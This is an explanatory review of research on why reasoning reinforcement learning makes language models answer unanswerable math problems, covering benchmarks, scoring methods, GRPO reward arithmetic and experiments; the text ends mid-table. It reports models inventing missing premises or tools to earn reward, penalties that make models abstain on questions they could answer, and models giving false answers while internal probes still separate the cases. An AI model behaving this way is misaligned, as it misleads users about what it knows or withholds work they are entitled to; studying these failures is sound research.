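# Why reasoning training makes language models answer problems that have no answer

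## What is an unanswerable problem, and what does it mean for a model to abstain?

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue a passage and, after further training, to answer questions and follow instructions. Since 2024, developers have also trained many of them to write out their reasoning at length before answering, which has made them far better at mathematics and programming. But when a question has no answer, or omits a fact needed to determine one, a model with this training often invents what is missing and gives a definite answer. The same model without this training would more often point out the gap. A model abstains when it gives no definite answer, whether its output is "I don't know", a statement of which fact is missing or a request for that fact.

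For example, a 1982 American school contest included "can not be determined" among the five options for a problem that does have an answer. Someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, starting from 1, and erases one of them. The remaining numbers average 35 + 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. *1982 AMC 12 Problem 28*, a page from the mathematics teaching site LIVE by Po-Shen Loh, shows that the list ran from 1 to 69 and that the erased number was 7.

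Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, give a version that no longer says where the list starts, which makes the formerly wrong option correct. If the list has n numbers and starts at a, the n − 1 numbers left on the board average 602/17, so they add up to 602(n − 1)/17. That sum must be a whole number, and 17 does not divide 602, so 17 must divide n − 1. The list therefore has 18, 35, 52, 69, 86 or more numbers, in steps of 17. Erasing one number from a run of consecutive integers moves the average by at most one half, so the midpoint of the list, a + (n − 1)/2, lies within one half of 602/17, or about 35.41. For each length, exactly one starting number satisfies this, and it is negative when the list has 86 or more numbers, so four lists are possible.

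| Numbers in the list | The list | Sum of the list | Sum after erasing | Erased number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27 to 44 | 639 | 602 | 37 |
| 35 | 18 to 52 | 1,225 | 1,204 | 21 |
| 52 | 10 to 61 | 1,846 | 1,806 | 40 |
| 69 | 1 to 69 | 2,415 | 2,408 | 7 |

Song and colleagues print two attempts at the altered problem by the same model after two different kinds of training. After standard training, which used only problems with a known answer, the model assumed the list had 18 numbers, which the problem doesn't state, and correctly calculated 37 from that assumption. After training that included some problems with no answer, the model ended with "I don't know", but it gave the wrong reason, that infinitely many combinations of starting number and length would fit, when there are four. So a model can abstain correctly for a wrong reason, and a scoring method that checks only the final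 words will give it full marks.

### What makes a question unanswerable

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, offer a formal definition of what went wrong on the blackboard. Let P be the premises of a problem and Q its question, and let F(P, Q) be the set of answers that resolve Q and follow logically from P. Take one premise away and call the remainder P′. The result is a missing-premise problem if and only if

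|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1.

Removing the premise changes the problem from one with exactly one valid answer to one with none or several. In the blackboard problem, the remaining premises allow the number to be 7, 21, 37 or 40. These could be counted as four valid answers, but strictly there are none, because the premises don't entail any single number. The definition works on either reading. The simplest problem of this kind that Fan and colleagues use asks for the value of a without giving any other information about a. A more natural one gives the price Kyle paid for last year's bestseller and asks for the original price, without mentioning the discount.

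Removing a premise is one of several ways to make a problem unanswerable. *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2024) counts a problem as unanswerable if it has no solution or more than one, which is roughly what "ill-posed" means. Its dataset, UMWP, contains 5,200 school-level word problems, half of them answerable and half made unanswerable by hand. Of the altered problems, 32% have information missing and 49% are vague. In one vague problem, Jack received "some" emails in the morning, 5 in the afternoon and 8 in the evening, and the question is how many more he received later in the day than in the morning. The rest include impossible conditions, such as triangles with no height, and questions about apples when the text describes oranges. SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math), the dataset of Song and colleagues,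 applies similar alterations to much harder competition problems and has a test set of 246 altered problems verified by people.

In all these examples the problem itself is faulty. Its writer could fix it with a sentence, but no amount of knowledge would help a model answer it as it stands. Other questions, such as whether we are alone in the universe, are clear, but nobody knows the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) collected 1,032 unanswerable questions from websites such as Quora. Most were of this second sort or were matters of taste and philosophy. They added 2,337 answerable questions to make the dataset SelfAware. Not all of its questions are factual, though researchers often use it as a test of factual questions. In a sample of 100 that Yin and colleagues sorted by hand, about a tenth were arithmetic problems with too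 many unknowns.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, covering six kinds of scenario. It separates ill-posed questions, which more detail would make answerable, from questions nobody can answer. If an owner knows only a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, the question is ill-posed because it leaves out the dog's weight. An unsolved scientific problem belongs to the second group because rewording it, however carefully, would not solve it.

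Then there are questions whose answer exists, and which somebody could look up, but which this particular model cannot answer. The fact may be obscure, or more recent than the model's training data. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field, treat this as a matter of the model's knowledge, and put both ill-posed questions and questions beyond anyone's knowledge under the heading of the query itself. (They also count refusals of harmful requests as abstention. AbstentionBench leaves those out, and so does the usage here.)

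The difference matters for testing because a dataset can label an ill-posed problem "unanswerable" for every model, but whether a model knows some fact depends on the model. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) calls this an open problem for benchmark design. For SelfAware, Yin and colleagues chose answerable questions that Wikipedia can settle, and inferred that the models had plausibly learnt the answers, but GPT-4 got only about 43% of them right. If it had replied "I don't know" to the rest, the scoring would have counted those honest replies as mistakes. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) therefore sorts SelfAware's questions into those a model answers correctly, those it answers wrongly and those that have no answer, and argues that a single threshold on the model's uncertainty cannot handle both of the last two groups. Most existing methods rely on such a threshold, and according to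 *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) they do not distinguish a defect in the question from a limit of the model.

The two cases probably require different skills too. A model can catch a missing premise by checking what the problem states against what the solution needs, whereas detecting that it can't recall a date requires some estimate of how reliable its memory is. Training might damage one skill but not the other, so evidence that a model abstains less on mathematics is not yet evidence that it abstains less on questions of fact.

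### How a model learns to reason

Developers train a chat model in stages. They first pretrain it on a huge amount of text, which produces a base model that is good at continuing a passage but does not reliably do what a user asks. In instruction tuning, they train it further on prompts paired with good responses. They often then use preference tuning, which compares responses to the same prompt and shifts the model towards the kind people prefer. The data for either of these later stages can include examples of abstention, since a person may well prefer a response that points out missing information to one that guesses.

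In reasoning reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes out an attempt at a problem whose answer the developers already have. A program compares the final answer with the key, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In the standard runs of Song and colleagues, the reward is 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Because the reward depends only on the final answer, the working before it, called the reasoning trace, can take whatever form helps the model get there. In practice, traces become long, with many changes of approach and much rechecking.

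Trace distillation is a cheaper way to get a reasoning model. Developers collect traces from a model that already reasons well and train another model to reproduce them, much as they would in instruction tuning. The second model learns to imitate text, with no reward for correct answers. To make DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, for example, developers trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the output of the much larger DeepSeek R1. Kirichenko and colleagues compare that model with its instruction-tuned original, a sensible comparison because the two share their architecture and pretraining. But a difference between them shows the effect of copying traces, and blaming reinforcement learning would take a further argument. Tülu 3, an open series of models, allows a cleaner test of the training stages because its developers released a checkpoint after each one.

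### How researchers score abstention

The strictest method is exact match. Song and colleagues append an instruction to every question telling the model that, if it does not know the answer, it should write "I don't know" in the box for its final answer. They count an abstention only if those words appear in the box. Scoring this way takes little effort and no interpretation. However, the instruction tells the model that abstaining is allowed, which ordinary users seldom do, and the method gives no credit for a response such as "that depends on where the list starts". A low score can therefore reflect failures to follow the format as well as guessing.

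Yin and colleagues, and later Sun and colleagues, used text similarity instead. Their programs compare pieces of a response with sentences expressing uncertainty, and count the response as an abstention if the similarity exceeds a threshold. For UMWP, Sun and colleagues also counted responses that gave a formula containing a variable, reasoning that the model had probably identified the unknown quantity. With this rule, the scores agreed better with human annotators for all five models they checked.

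Fan and colleagues decided the opposite. They pass the last two paragraphs of each response to GPT-4o, which acts as a judge, and for two of their datasets the instructions say that a formula with variables is an answer. If a model replied to the problem about Jack's emails with "13 − x", where x is the number in the morning, it would have abstained by the rule of Sun and colleagues and failed to abstain by that of Fan and colleagues. (One might reasonably think that it is the best reply available.)

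Researchers now commonly use a second model to judge whether a response abstains, and the results depend heavily on the judge's instructions. AbstentionBench defines abstention broadly, so caveats, requests for clarification and partial answers can all count. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) uses almost the same instructions but adds "making assumptions" to the list. Under those instructions, a model that openly assumed 18 numbers and answered 37 might count as abstaining. Abstention rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and a before-and-after comparison under one scoring rule is more reliable.

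Judges also make mistakes. AbstentionBench uses a small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which agreed with human labels on 88% of a test sample. It recognised 83% of the real abstentions, against 77% for GPT-4o in the same role, though GPT-4o wrongly counted fewer responses as abstentions. The sample came from the general-knowledge datasets and from responses by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model, so the 88% may not hold for a reasoning model's answers in mathematics. The judge also sees whether the question is labelled as calling for abstention. Its prompt warns that this label can be noisy, but the label could still sway borderline verdicts. The judge usually reads only the final answer, so a model gets no credit for doubts that it expresses in its reasoning trace and then drops.

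The main measure is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would score 100%, so recall needs to be paired with a measure of over-abstention, the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains. Some papers instead report precision, the share of all abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions, or F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. But precision depends on the mix of questions, because a test with fewer answerable questions gives a model fewer chances to abstain wrongly. A perfect F1 isn't realistic either, since five volunteers averaged 93% on a sample of UMWP and two averaged 85% on a sample of SelfAware.

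Recall has two definitions. Suppose a test has 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions. A model abstains on 60 of the unanswerable questions and answers all the answerable ones, getting 80 right and 20 wrong. By AbstentionBench's definition, its recall is 60/100, or 60%. The formula in the survey by Wen and colleagues adds the 20 wrong answers to the denominator, which gives 60/120, or 50%. If the model improved enough to answer all 100 answerable questions correctly but abstained exactly as before, the survey's figure would rise to 60%, even though nothing had changed on the unanswerable questions. Reasoning training usually raises accuracy, so the survey's version of recall could hide part of a fall in abstention. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a benchmark in Arctic science, uses a definition like the survey's and points out the difference. Below, recall means the share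 of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.

How much over-abstention matters depends on the models being tested. Kirichenko and colleagues report their benchmark's main results as recall because precision was close to 1 on most of their datasets, meaning the models rarely abstained when they should have answered. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B was an exception in tests by Fan and colleagues. It abstained on 38.5% of competition problems with a premise removed, more than any other model they tested. But it also abstained on 11.5% of the intact problems, compared with 1.9% for GPT-4o, so some of its lead is probably due to general caution.

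Training a model to abstain increases the risk that it will abstain too often. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) scores seven reasoning models separately on answerable and unanswerable questions, so a loss on one kind is visible even when there is a gain on the other. Song and colleagues also report results for both kinds of question, but for answerable ones they give only accuracy, which counts a needless "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

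## Why would rewarding correct answers teach a model not to abstain?

Suppose a model solves a given problem with probability p. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, answering scores p on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing therefore has the higher average score whenever p is above zero, even if the model is right once in a thousand attempts. The same scoring is common outside mathematics. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes it as the standard binary reward for short factual questions.

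Training never works out these averages. It samples responses and makes some of them more likely. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for reasoning reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to the same problem. Each response then gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. (The usual version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the size of these pushes but not their direction.)

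If a group of eight responses has three correct answers, four wrong answers and one "I don't know", the average reward is 3/8, or 0.375.

| Response | Number | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 1 | +0.625 |
| Wrong | 4 | 0 | −0.375 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | −0.375 |

The abstention gets the same negative advantage as each wrong answer. But the wrong and correct responses all chose to answer, and the advantages of these seven responses add up to 3 × 0.625 − 4 × 0.375 = 0.375. So training reinforces answering overall, even though most of the answers were wrong, and discourages abstaining by the same amount.

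*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) derives the average size of such a push for any two competing verdicts. For a model that answers with probability h and otherwise abstains, the average is (n − 1) × h(1 − h) × p for a group of n responses under a binary reward, where p is the probability that an answer is correct. The push is zero if the model never solves the problem, because when all the responses in a group fail, whether through wrong answers or abstentions, every reward equals the average and the group changes nothing. The binary reward therefore works against abstention only on problems that the model sometimes solves. These can include very hard problems, because at p = 1% about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a correct answer. The push is also zero if the model never abstains on the problem, since training can discourage only responses that it samples.

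### Why this does not yet explain the loss

This explains why a model would stop abstaining on difficult problems that have answers, but it doesn't directly explain why it would stop on problems that have none. Developers need an answer key to compute the reward, so an ordinary training set contains no unanswerable problems, apart from occasional mistakes. In the standard runs of Song and colleagues, the model could always write "I don't know", but it would never have been rewarded for doing so. It still came to abstain less often on unanswerable problems. Since the training updates were computed on answerable problems, the model must have generalised this change from them.

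Some generalisation of this kind is expected, because all problems share the model's weights. To first order, an update on one problem shifts the model's verdict on another in proportion to the inner product of their gradients, which measures how similarly the two verdicts respond to a change in the weights. Bottman and Oblomkov measured these inner products in two small models that judge whether a Python function is correct. By this measure, an update on buggy programs shifted the verdict on correct programs about as far as an update on correct programs did (1.08 times as far in one model and 0.93 times in the other).

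Bottman and Oblomkov then trained one of these models, a 3-billion-parameter coder, on buggy programs alone. Its average reward was higher when it called a program buggy and gave an input on which the program fails than when it called the program correct. Before training, the model labelled 80% of correct programs as correct. This fell to 42% after 10 steps, 2% after 20 and zero after 30, although no correct program had appeared in training. This closely parallels abstention, since a model trained only on answerable problems also sees only cases where one verdict is rewarded. But this was a single run, and they had fine-tuned the model to open its response with the verdict. A reasoning model usually decides whether to abstain after a long trace that differs from problem to problem, which might weaken the link between problems. They did not measure that link between answerable and unanswerable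 mathematics problems.

The push against abstention depends on h(1 − h), which is small on ordinary training problems because models rarely abstain on them. The model that Bottman and Oblomkov used for their abstention runs abstained on 2% of school-level word problems before training, so h(1 − h) was about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for a model that abstains half the time. Because training has so few abstentions to discourage, part of the drop in abstention may come from other habits that training reinforces because they help solve problems, such as carrying on when stuck or filling in a plausible value.

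### A habit of answering, a faulty reward or no reason to stop

In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Srijith Ravikumar argues that reinforcement learning on word problems teaches a model a general habit of always producing a number, which it then applies to questions it should decline. His evidence comes from other people's experiments, mainly those in *The Reasoning Trap* by Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) (a different Yin from the one who built SelfAware).

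Yin, Sha and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that involve no software tools. At intervals, they gave it requests that only a tool could fulfil, such as the current time in a particular village, with either no tool or an irrelevant one. The right response was to say that it lacked the tool. As accuracy on the word problems rose, so did the share of responses that invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one. This is good evidence that training on solvable problems can make a model less likely to say that it can't do a different kind of task. But the experiment tested missing tools, which may be easier or harder to detect than missing premises.

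Another of their experiments suggests that the reward is not the only cause. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct twice on tool-use tasks, with the same data and the same reward, but only one run required the model to write out its reasoning before acting. With no tool available, the original model made one up in 34.8% of cases. Training without the reasoning step raised this to 41.4%, and training with it to 90.2%. Yin, Sha and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step matters more than reinforcement learning as such. However, the model trained with reasoning also learned the task much better (its reward rose from 0.22 to 0.45, against 0.28 for the other model), so the two models differed in how much they had learned as well as in whether they had to reason first.

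Song and colleagues attribute the problem to a mismatch between what the reward measures and what the model is uncertain about. They suggest that refusals are too rare in the training signal or receive no reward. This explanation restates the arithmetic above, and they offer it as an interpretation of their results. They show that abstention rises when the training set includes unanswerable problems and rewards abstaining on them, but this remedy could work even if the original cause were something else. A more direct test would train two models on the same answerable problems, exclude abstaining responses from one model's updates, and compare both models on unanswerable problems.

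The remaining suggestion is that the reward gives a model no reason to stop. Tsvilodub and colleagues, in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models identified missing information within about the first quarter of their traces but then kept going. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes the same pattern. If only the final answer counts, a model loses no reward by writing more, and each new attempt is another chance to reach an answer that might earn the reward.

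Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four models with three rewards, two of which penalised long or redundant traces. All three raised abstention, including the one given only for a correct response. With that reward, traces on unanswerable questions shortened only slightly, from an average of 1,261 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,170. The models therefore learned to abstain more often without learning to stop much earlier, which is evidence against the idea that models fail to abstain mainly because nothing pushes them to stop reasoning. The evidence is limited, because about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable and abstaining on them earned the reward, which is very unlike ordinary reasoning training.

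Of the three explanations, the general habit has the most direct support, which comes from experiments with tools. All three could also be true together, since a reward that ignores abstention could produce a habit of answering, and that habit could take the form of long traces.

### What changes with a penalty for wrong answers

If the trouble is that a wrong answer costs no more than an abstention, the obvious repair is to make it cost more. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. Answering now earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is better than abstaining if and only if

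p > λ/(1 + λ), or equivalently λ < λ* = p/(1 − p).

This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970 for recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. With λ = 0, the reward is binary, and a model should answer if it has any chance of being right. With λ = 1, it should answer if it is more likely right than wrong, and with λ = 9, only if it is more than 90% sure. *TIAR* (2026) argues against the common choice of λ = 1 because it fixes the threshold at one half, however hard the questions are.

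In the group of eight above, a penalty of 1 lowers the average reward to −0.125. Relative to that average, the correct responses get +1.125, the wrong ones −0.875 and the abstention +0.125. Training now favours abstaining, which is the right choice under Chow's rule because only three of the seven attempts succeeded. The penalty matters even more when every attempt fails. In a group of seven wrong answers and one abstention, the binary reward favours no response over another, whereas a penalty of 1 gives the abstention +0.875.

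That last effect is also a reason to keep the binary reward. A model improves at hard problems by attempting them, and *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) argues that binary rewards preserve these opportunities to learn because groups without a correct response don't update the model. In experiments on short factual questions, *KARL* (2026) found that groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions dominated early training under a fixed penalty and drove the model into an "abstention trap" that prevented gains in accuracy. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) similarly warns that a model that has learned to abstain on difficult questions may no longer attempt them.

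### How a penalty silences a model

Bottman and Oblomkov tested Chow's threshold. They took Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, and trained it with GRPO on the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K. The prompt asked for a number, or for "I don't know" if the model was not sure. Before training, they sampled eight responses to each of 2,000 problems and found that the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. So p = 0.701, and the predicted threshold is λ* = 0.701/0.299 = 2.34. They trained at four penalties for 100 steps and then tested the models on 500 problems kept out of training.

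| Penalty | λ | Accuracy at which answering pays | Runs | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ*/4 | 0.59 | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 0.8λ* | 1.88 | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 1.25λ* | 2.93 | 75% | 1 | 6% |
| 4λ* | 9.38 | 90% | 2 | At least 99% in both |

Below the threshold, abstention stayed close to its starting level of 2%. Far above it, the model abstained on almost every problem, including every test problem it had solved in all eight samples before training. Applying Chow's rule to each problem separately would have meant continuing to answer those.

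In the run at 1.25λ*, the model still answered 94% of the problems even though the penalty was above the threshold. But λ* depends on the model's accuracy before training, and accuracy improved. Within 40 steps the model was right more than 75% of the time when it answered, which was enough to give answering a higher expected reward than abstaining at this penalty. Abstaining on the hard problems could have produced the same rise by itself, but Bottman and Oblomkov note that accuracy also rose at λ*/4, where the model hardly abstained, from 71% to 79% in one run and from 73% to 79% in the other. At 4λ*, accuracy reached 80% and 77%, well short of the 90% needed, and answers disappeared from the training samples somewhere between steps 40 and 80. Their title calls this a "race" because a model gets better at a task only while it keeps attempting it, and a harsh penalty can end the attempts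 before the model improves enough.

At 1.25λ*, the model abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight samples before training, and on 1% of the rest. So a penalty near the threshold can produce a little of the intended selectivity, but this does not explain why a larger penalty did not produce more.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, offer a mathematical explanation. Let q be the model's chance of being right on a particular question, and let v be the log-odds that it answers, so that it answers with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^−v). The expected reward on that question is σ(v) × m, where m = (1 + λ)q − λ is what answering earns on average. The gradient with respect to v is

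σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × m.

If every question had its own separate v, training would raise v where m is positive and lower it where m is negative. Che and colleagues prove that the model would then end up following Chow's rule, provided that any term tying it to the original model is weak enough. But in a real network, questions share parameters. Suppose half of the questions have q = 0.95 and half have q = 0.45, for an average accuracy of 70%, and set λ = 9. Then m is 0.5 on the easy half and −4.5 on the hard half. If both halves share a general tendency to answer, the hard questions lower it nine times as strongly as the easy ones raise it, so the model begins to abstain on questions it should answer.

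Once this has gone far enough, it is difficult to undo. The factor σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so the gradient fades as the answers disappear. In practice, most groups then consist of eight abstentions with a reward of 0 each, and nothing pushes the model back towards answering. Developers often add a term that pulls a model towards its original behaviour, and one might expect this to help. Che and colleagues show that for the usual choice of term, the pull contains the same vanishing factor. (Bottman and Oblomkov's runs included such a term, with a small weight, and it did not save the runs at 4λ*.)

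Che and colleagues also reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a mixture of trivia questions on which answering everything would lose points on average. They followed 500 questions that the model knew well and had not trained on. Within ten steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. The model had not forgotten the answers, since it was still right 94 to 97% of the time when the researchers forced it to answer. When they repeated the runs without the reward signal from the questions it knew poorly, the median stayed at 1.000, which shows that losing points on those questions had made the model stop answering the ones it knew well.

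The usual form of GRPO adds another distortion because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose one of eight responses answers and the other seven abstain. After the division, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The size of the penalty therefore has no effect here, and the effective threshold is 50%. Bottman and Oblomkov trained without the division. By their analysis, dividing would move the threshold, so the threshold they tested may not hold for a standard implementation.

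Both teams tested abstention only on small Qwen2.5 models from 2024, with 1.5 billion parameters in most runs and 7 billion in a few by Che and colleagues. Che and colleagues also made the model decide whether to answer at its first token, before it could reason. Their 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering as quickly as the smaller one but started again after more than 6,000 steps. These runs show how a penalty can cause over-abstention, but not what happens to abstention on unanswerable problems, because every problem in GSM8K has an answer.

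### Does the model still know?

A model that stops giving an honest response might have lost the information behind it, or might only have stopped reporting it. Bottman and Oblomkov studied this with a logic task in which each problem lists some facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. The model received a fixed reward for saying that the goal follows, even without a valid proof. It was rewarded for saying that the goal doesn't follow only if it also correctly listed everything that does. When the average reward for an honest attempt was lower than the fixed reward, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct usually ended up claiming that nearly every goal follows. Bottman and Oblomkov examined ten models that had collapsed in this way, four trained with this reward and six with a control version that rewarded "doesn't follow" answers at random, without checking the list.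 All ten gave that answer for at most 1% of the goals that don't follow.

Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a probe, a linear classifier, to the model's internal activations to tell the two kinds of problem apart. They applied it unchanged to the ten collapsed models. Given one problem of each kind, it still ranked them correctly 92 to 99% of the time. But with its original cutoff, it misclassified 55 to 98% of the goals that don't follow. The internal signal had shifted in the same direction as the model's answers, but it still differed between the two kinds of problem.

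Every problem in this task had a definite answer, and the honest response was to give it and back it up, so the task did not test abstention. The result makes it more plausible that a model that has stopped abstaining can still tell a complete problem from one with a missing premise, but showing that would take a probe trained on such problems.

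## How far does abstention fall when models are trained by reinforcement learning on math?

Song and colleagues tested four open models on unanswerable problems before and after reinforcement learning on problems that all had answers, and found that abstention almost disappeared. Most later comparisons also show a fall, but usually of only a few percentage points.

All four models date from 2024. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B are base models, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been instruction-tuned. The training problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 competition problems with known answers. Song and colleagues kept 300 for testing and trained the models on the other 40,007. Every question ended with the instruction that allows "I don't know".

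The training used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO. In PPO, a second network called the critic predicts the reward a response will get, and the advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction. If the model sometimes solves a problem, an accurate critic predicts a reward between 0 and 1. A correct answer then has a positive advantage, while a wrong answer and an "I don't know" have the same negative advantage, as in GRPO. Each of the 200 training steps used 1,024 responses, one per problem, so a full run included about five attempts at each problem.

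### Making competition problems unanswerable

Song and colleagues built SUM by having o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, rewrite DeepScaleR problems so that they no longer had an answer. Their prompt described five kinds of change and gave an example of each.

| Alteration | Example in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Delete a key condition | Parents pledge money to charity for each kilometre that their daughter runs, but the problem no longer gives the length of the race |
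| Make a key condition vague | "20 white pebbles" becomes "more than 20 white pebbles" |
| Make a condition impossible | A machine that made 30 cans every 30 minutes now makes them every 0 minutes |
| Ask about something absent | Three people share 600 marbles, and the question is how many a fourth person has |
| Delete the question | A question about a sister's age is cut down to "How?" |

The model could choose whichever alteration suited a problem, or leave the problem unchanged. The prompt also included instructions to try solving the altered version, to change it again if the attempt succeeded, and to avoid words such as "unspecified" that would reveal that the problem had no answer.

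Many of the original problems are so hard that checking whether an altered version has an answer takes real mathematical skill. Two of the three researchers therefore reviewed 300 random samples from o3-mini and from GPT-4o, which they had also considered for altering the problems. They judged 86.93% of o3-mini's alterations correct, compared with 66.78% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o often left the problem solvable or made it obviously unanswerable.

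The reviewers' agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.519, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each reviewer had passed about 77% of the problems, roughly the average of the two rates above, they would have agreed on 65% by chance, and a κ of 0.519 would mean that they agreed on about 83%. Two people with the right expertise would therefore have disagreed about whether roughly one problem in six had an answer.

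Such errors matter most for runs that train on SUM. The standard runs trained on no altered problems, and their SUM test set contained only the 246 problems that people had verified. The other math test used 600 of the easier, hand-altered word problems from UMWP.

### What happened to the four models

After standard training, the models abstained on the following shares of the unanswerable problems.

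| Model | Kind | UMWP | SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 8% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Base | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 0% | 0% |

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had abstained on 30% of the UMWP problems. Its abstentions on the 600-problem test fell from about 180 to 48, a drop far too large to be explained by the choice of test problems. Song and colleagues give only this 30% starting rate as a number and show the other starting rates in a bar chart. They report that abstention fell for every model on all three unanswerable test sets, including SelfAware. Averaged over those sets, all four models started between 0 and 20%.

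Song and colleagues give two different abstention rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained without unanswerable problems. Their description of how abstention changed during training gives an average of about 20 to 25%, but their table of final results gives 1% or less on all three test sets. The higher figure may describe the beginning of the run, since it is close to the starting range. They also report a single result for each model, so we can't tell how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

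### What "more than 80%" measures

Song and colleagues say in their abstract that standard training "could reduce model refusal rates by more than 80%". This must be a relative fall, because an average refusal rate that starts at 20% or less cannot fall by 80 percentage points. The only case with both a starting and a final rate is the fall from 30% to 8%, which is 22 points, or 73% of the starting rate. The figure of more than 80% must therefore describe other combinations of model and test.

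A relative fall in abstention can look large when a model rarely abstained before training. A model that goes from 10% to 1% has lost 90% of its abstentions, but it guesses on only nine more problems in every hundred. A model that started at 2%, or about five problems on the SUM test set, could stop abstaining entirely and still behave almost exactly as before. The change in percentage points is more useful to a user because it gives the number of extra guesses per hundred problems.

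If a model already guesses on nearly every unanswerable problem before training, the experiment also can't show how much the same training would reduce abstention in a model that abstains well. In Bottman and Oblomkov's low-penalty runs, for example, the abstention rate barely changed, but it started at only 2%, so this is little evidence that the training is harmless.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues report that abstention fell from 0.03% to zero when they used GRPO to train Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct, a small IBM model, on hard mathematics problems that all have answers. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, −0.25 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so abstaining was the better choice on any problem the model had less than a 37.5% chance of solving. Jha and colleagues attribute the result to too little exploration, since the model said "I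 don't know" so rarely before this training that there was almost nothing to reinforce.

### Smaller falls on a broader benchmark

The Tülu 3 checkpoints allow a before-and-after comparison of models that abstained much more often to begin with. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the underlying Llama 3.1 base models on AbstentionBench, then the Tülu checkpoints after instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The last stage used PPO on math problems and on instructions that a program can check, such as to use a particular format.

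In the 8-billion-parameter version, average recall was 44% in the base model, 43% after instruction tuning, 53% after preference tuning and 51% after reinforcement learning. In the 70-billion-parameter version, it went from 49% to 57%, 67% and then 66%. Kirichenko and colleagues call the fall in the last stage "surprising" and suspect that a clear-cut reward unduly influences how models treat uncertain questions. That may be right, but the fall is small in both versions. Because the figures are rounded, the true fall at 70 billion parameters could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two points.

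The last stage changed accuracy just as little, from 74% to 75% in the smaller version, while the larger one stayed at 79%. This stage may have been too light to change much on this benchmark. Some of the earlier gains may come from practice on similar questions, because Tülu's training data include part of CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply comply with, and AbstentionBench includes other questions from CoCoNot.

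Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a closer replication on newer models in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, as well as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on 9,484 mathematical reasoning traces written by a much larger Qwen3 model. They then trained each model with GRPO on 10,659 math problems, rewarding a correct answer with 1 point and a validly formatted one with 0.2. They ran AbstentionBench before and after GRPO, using a prompt that did not mention abstention.

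The table shows recall in percent for both studies. "Before RL" means after preference tuning for Tülu 3 and after fine-tuning on traces for the other models. The two teams used different judges, so the Tülu 3 rows are not directly comparable with the rest.

| Model | Starting model | Before RL | After RL | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B | 49 | 67 | 66 | −1 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 44 | 53 | 51 | −2 |
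| Qwen3 14B | 38.7 | 47.2 | 45.2 | −2.0 |
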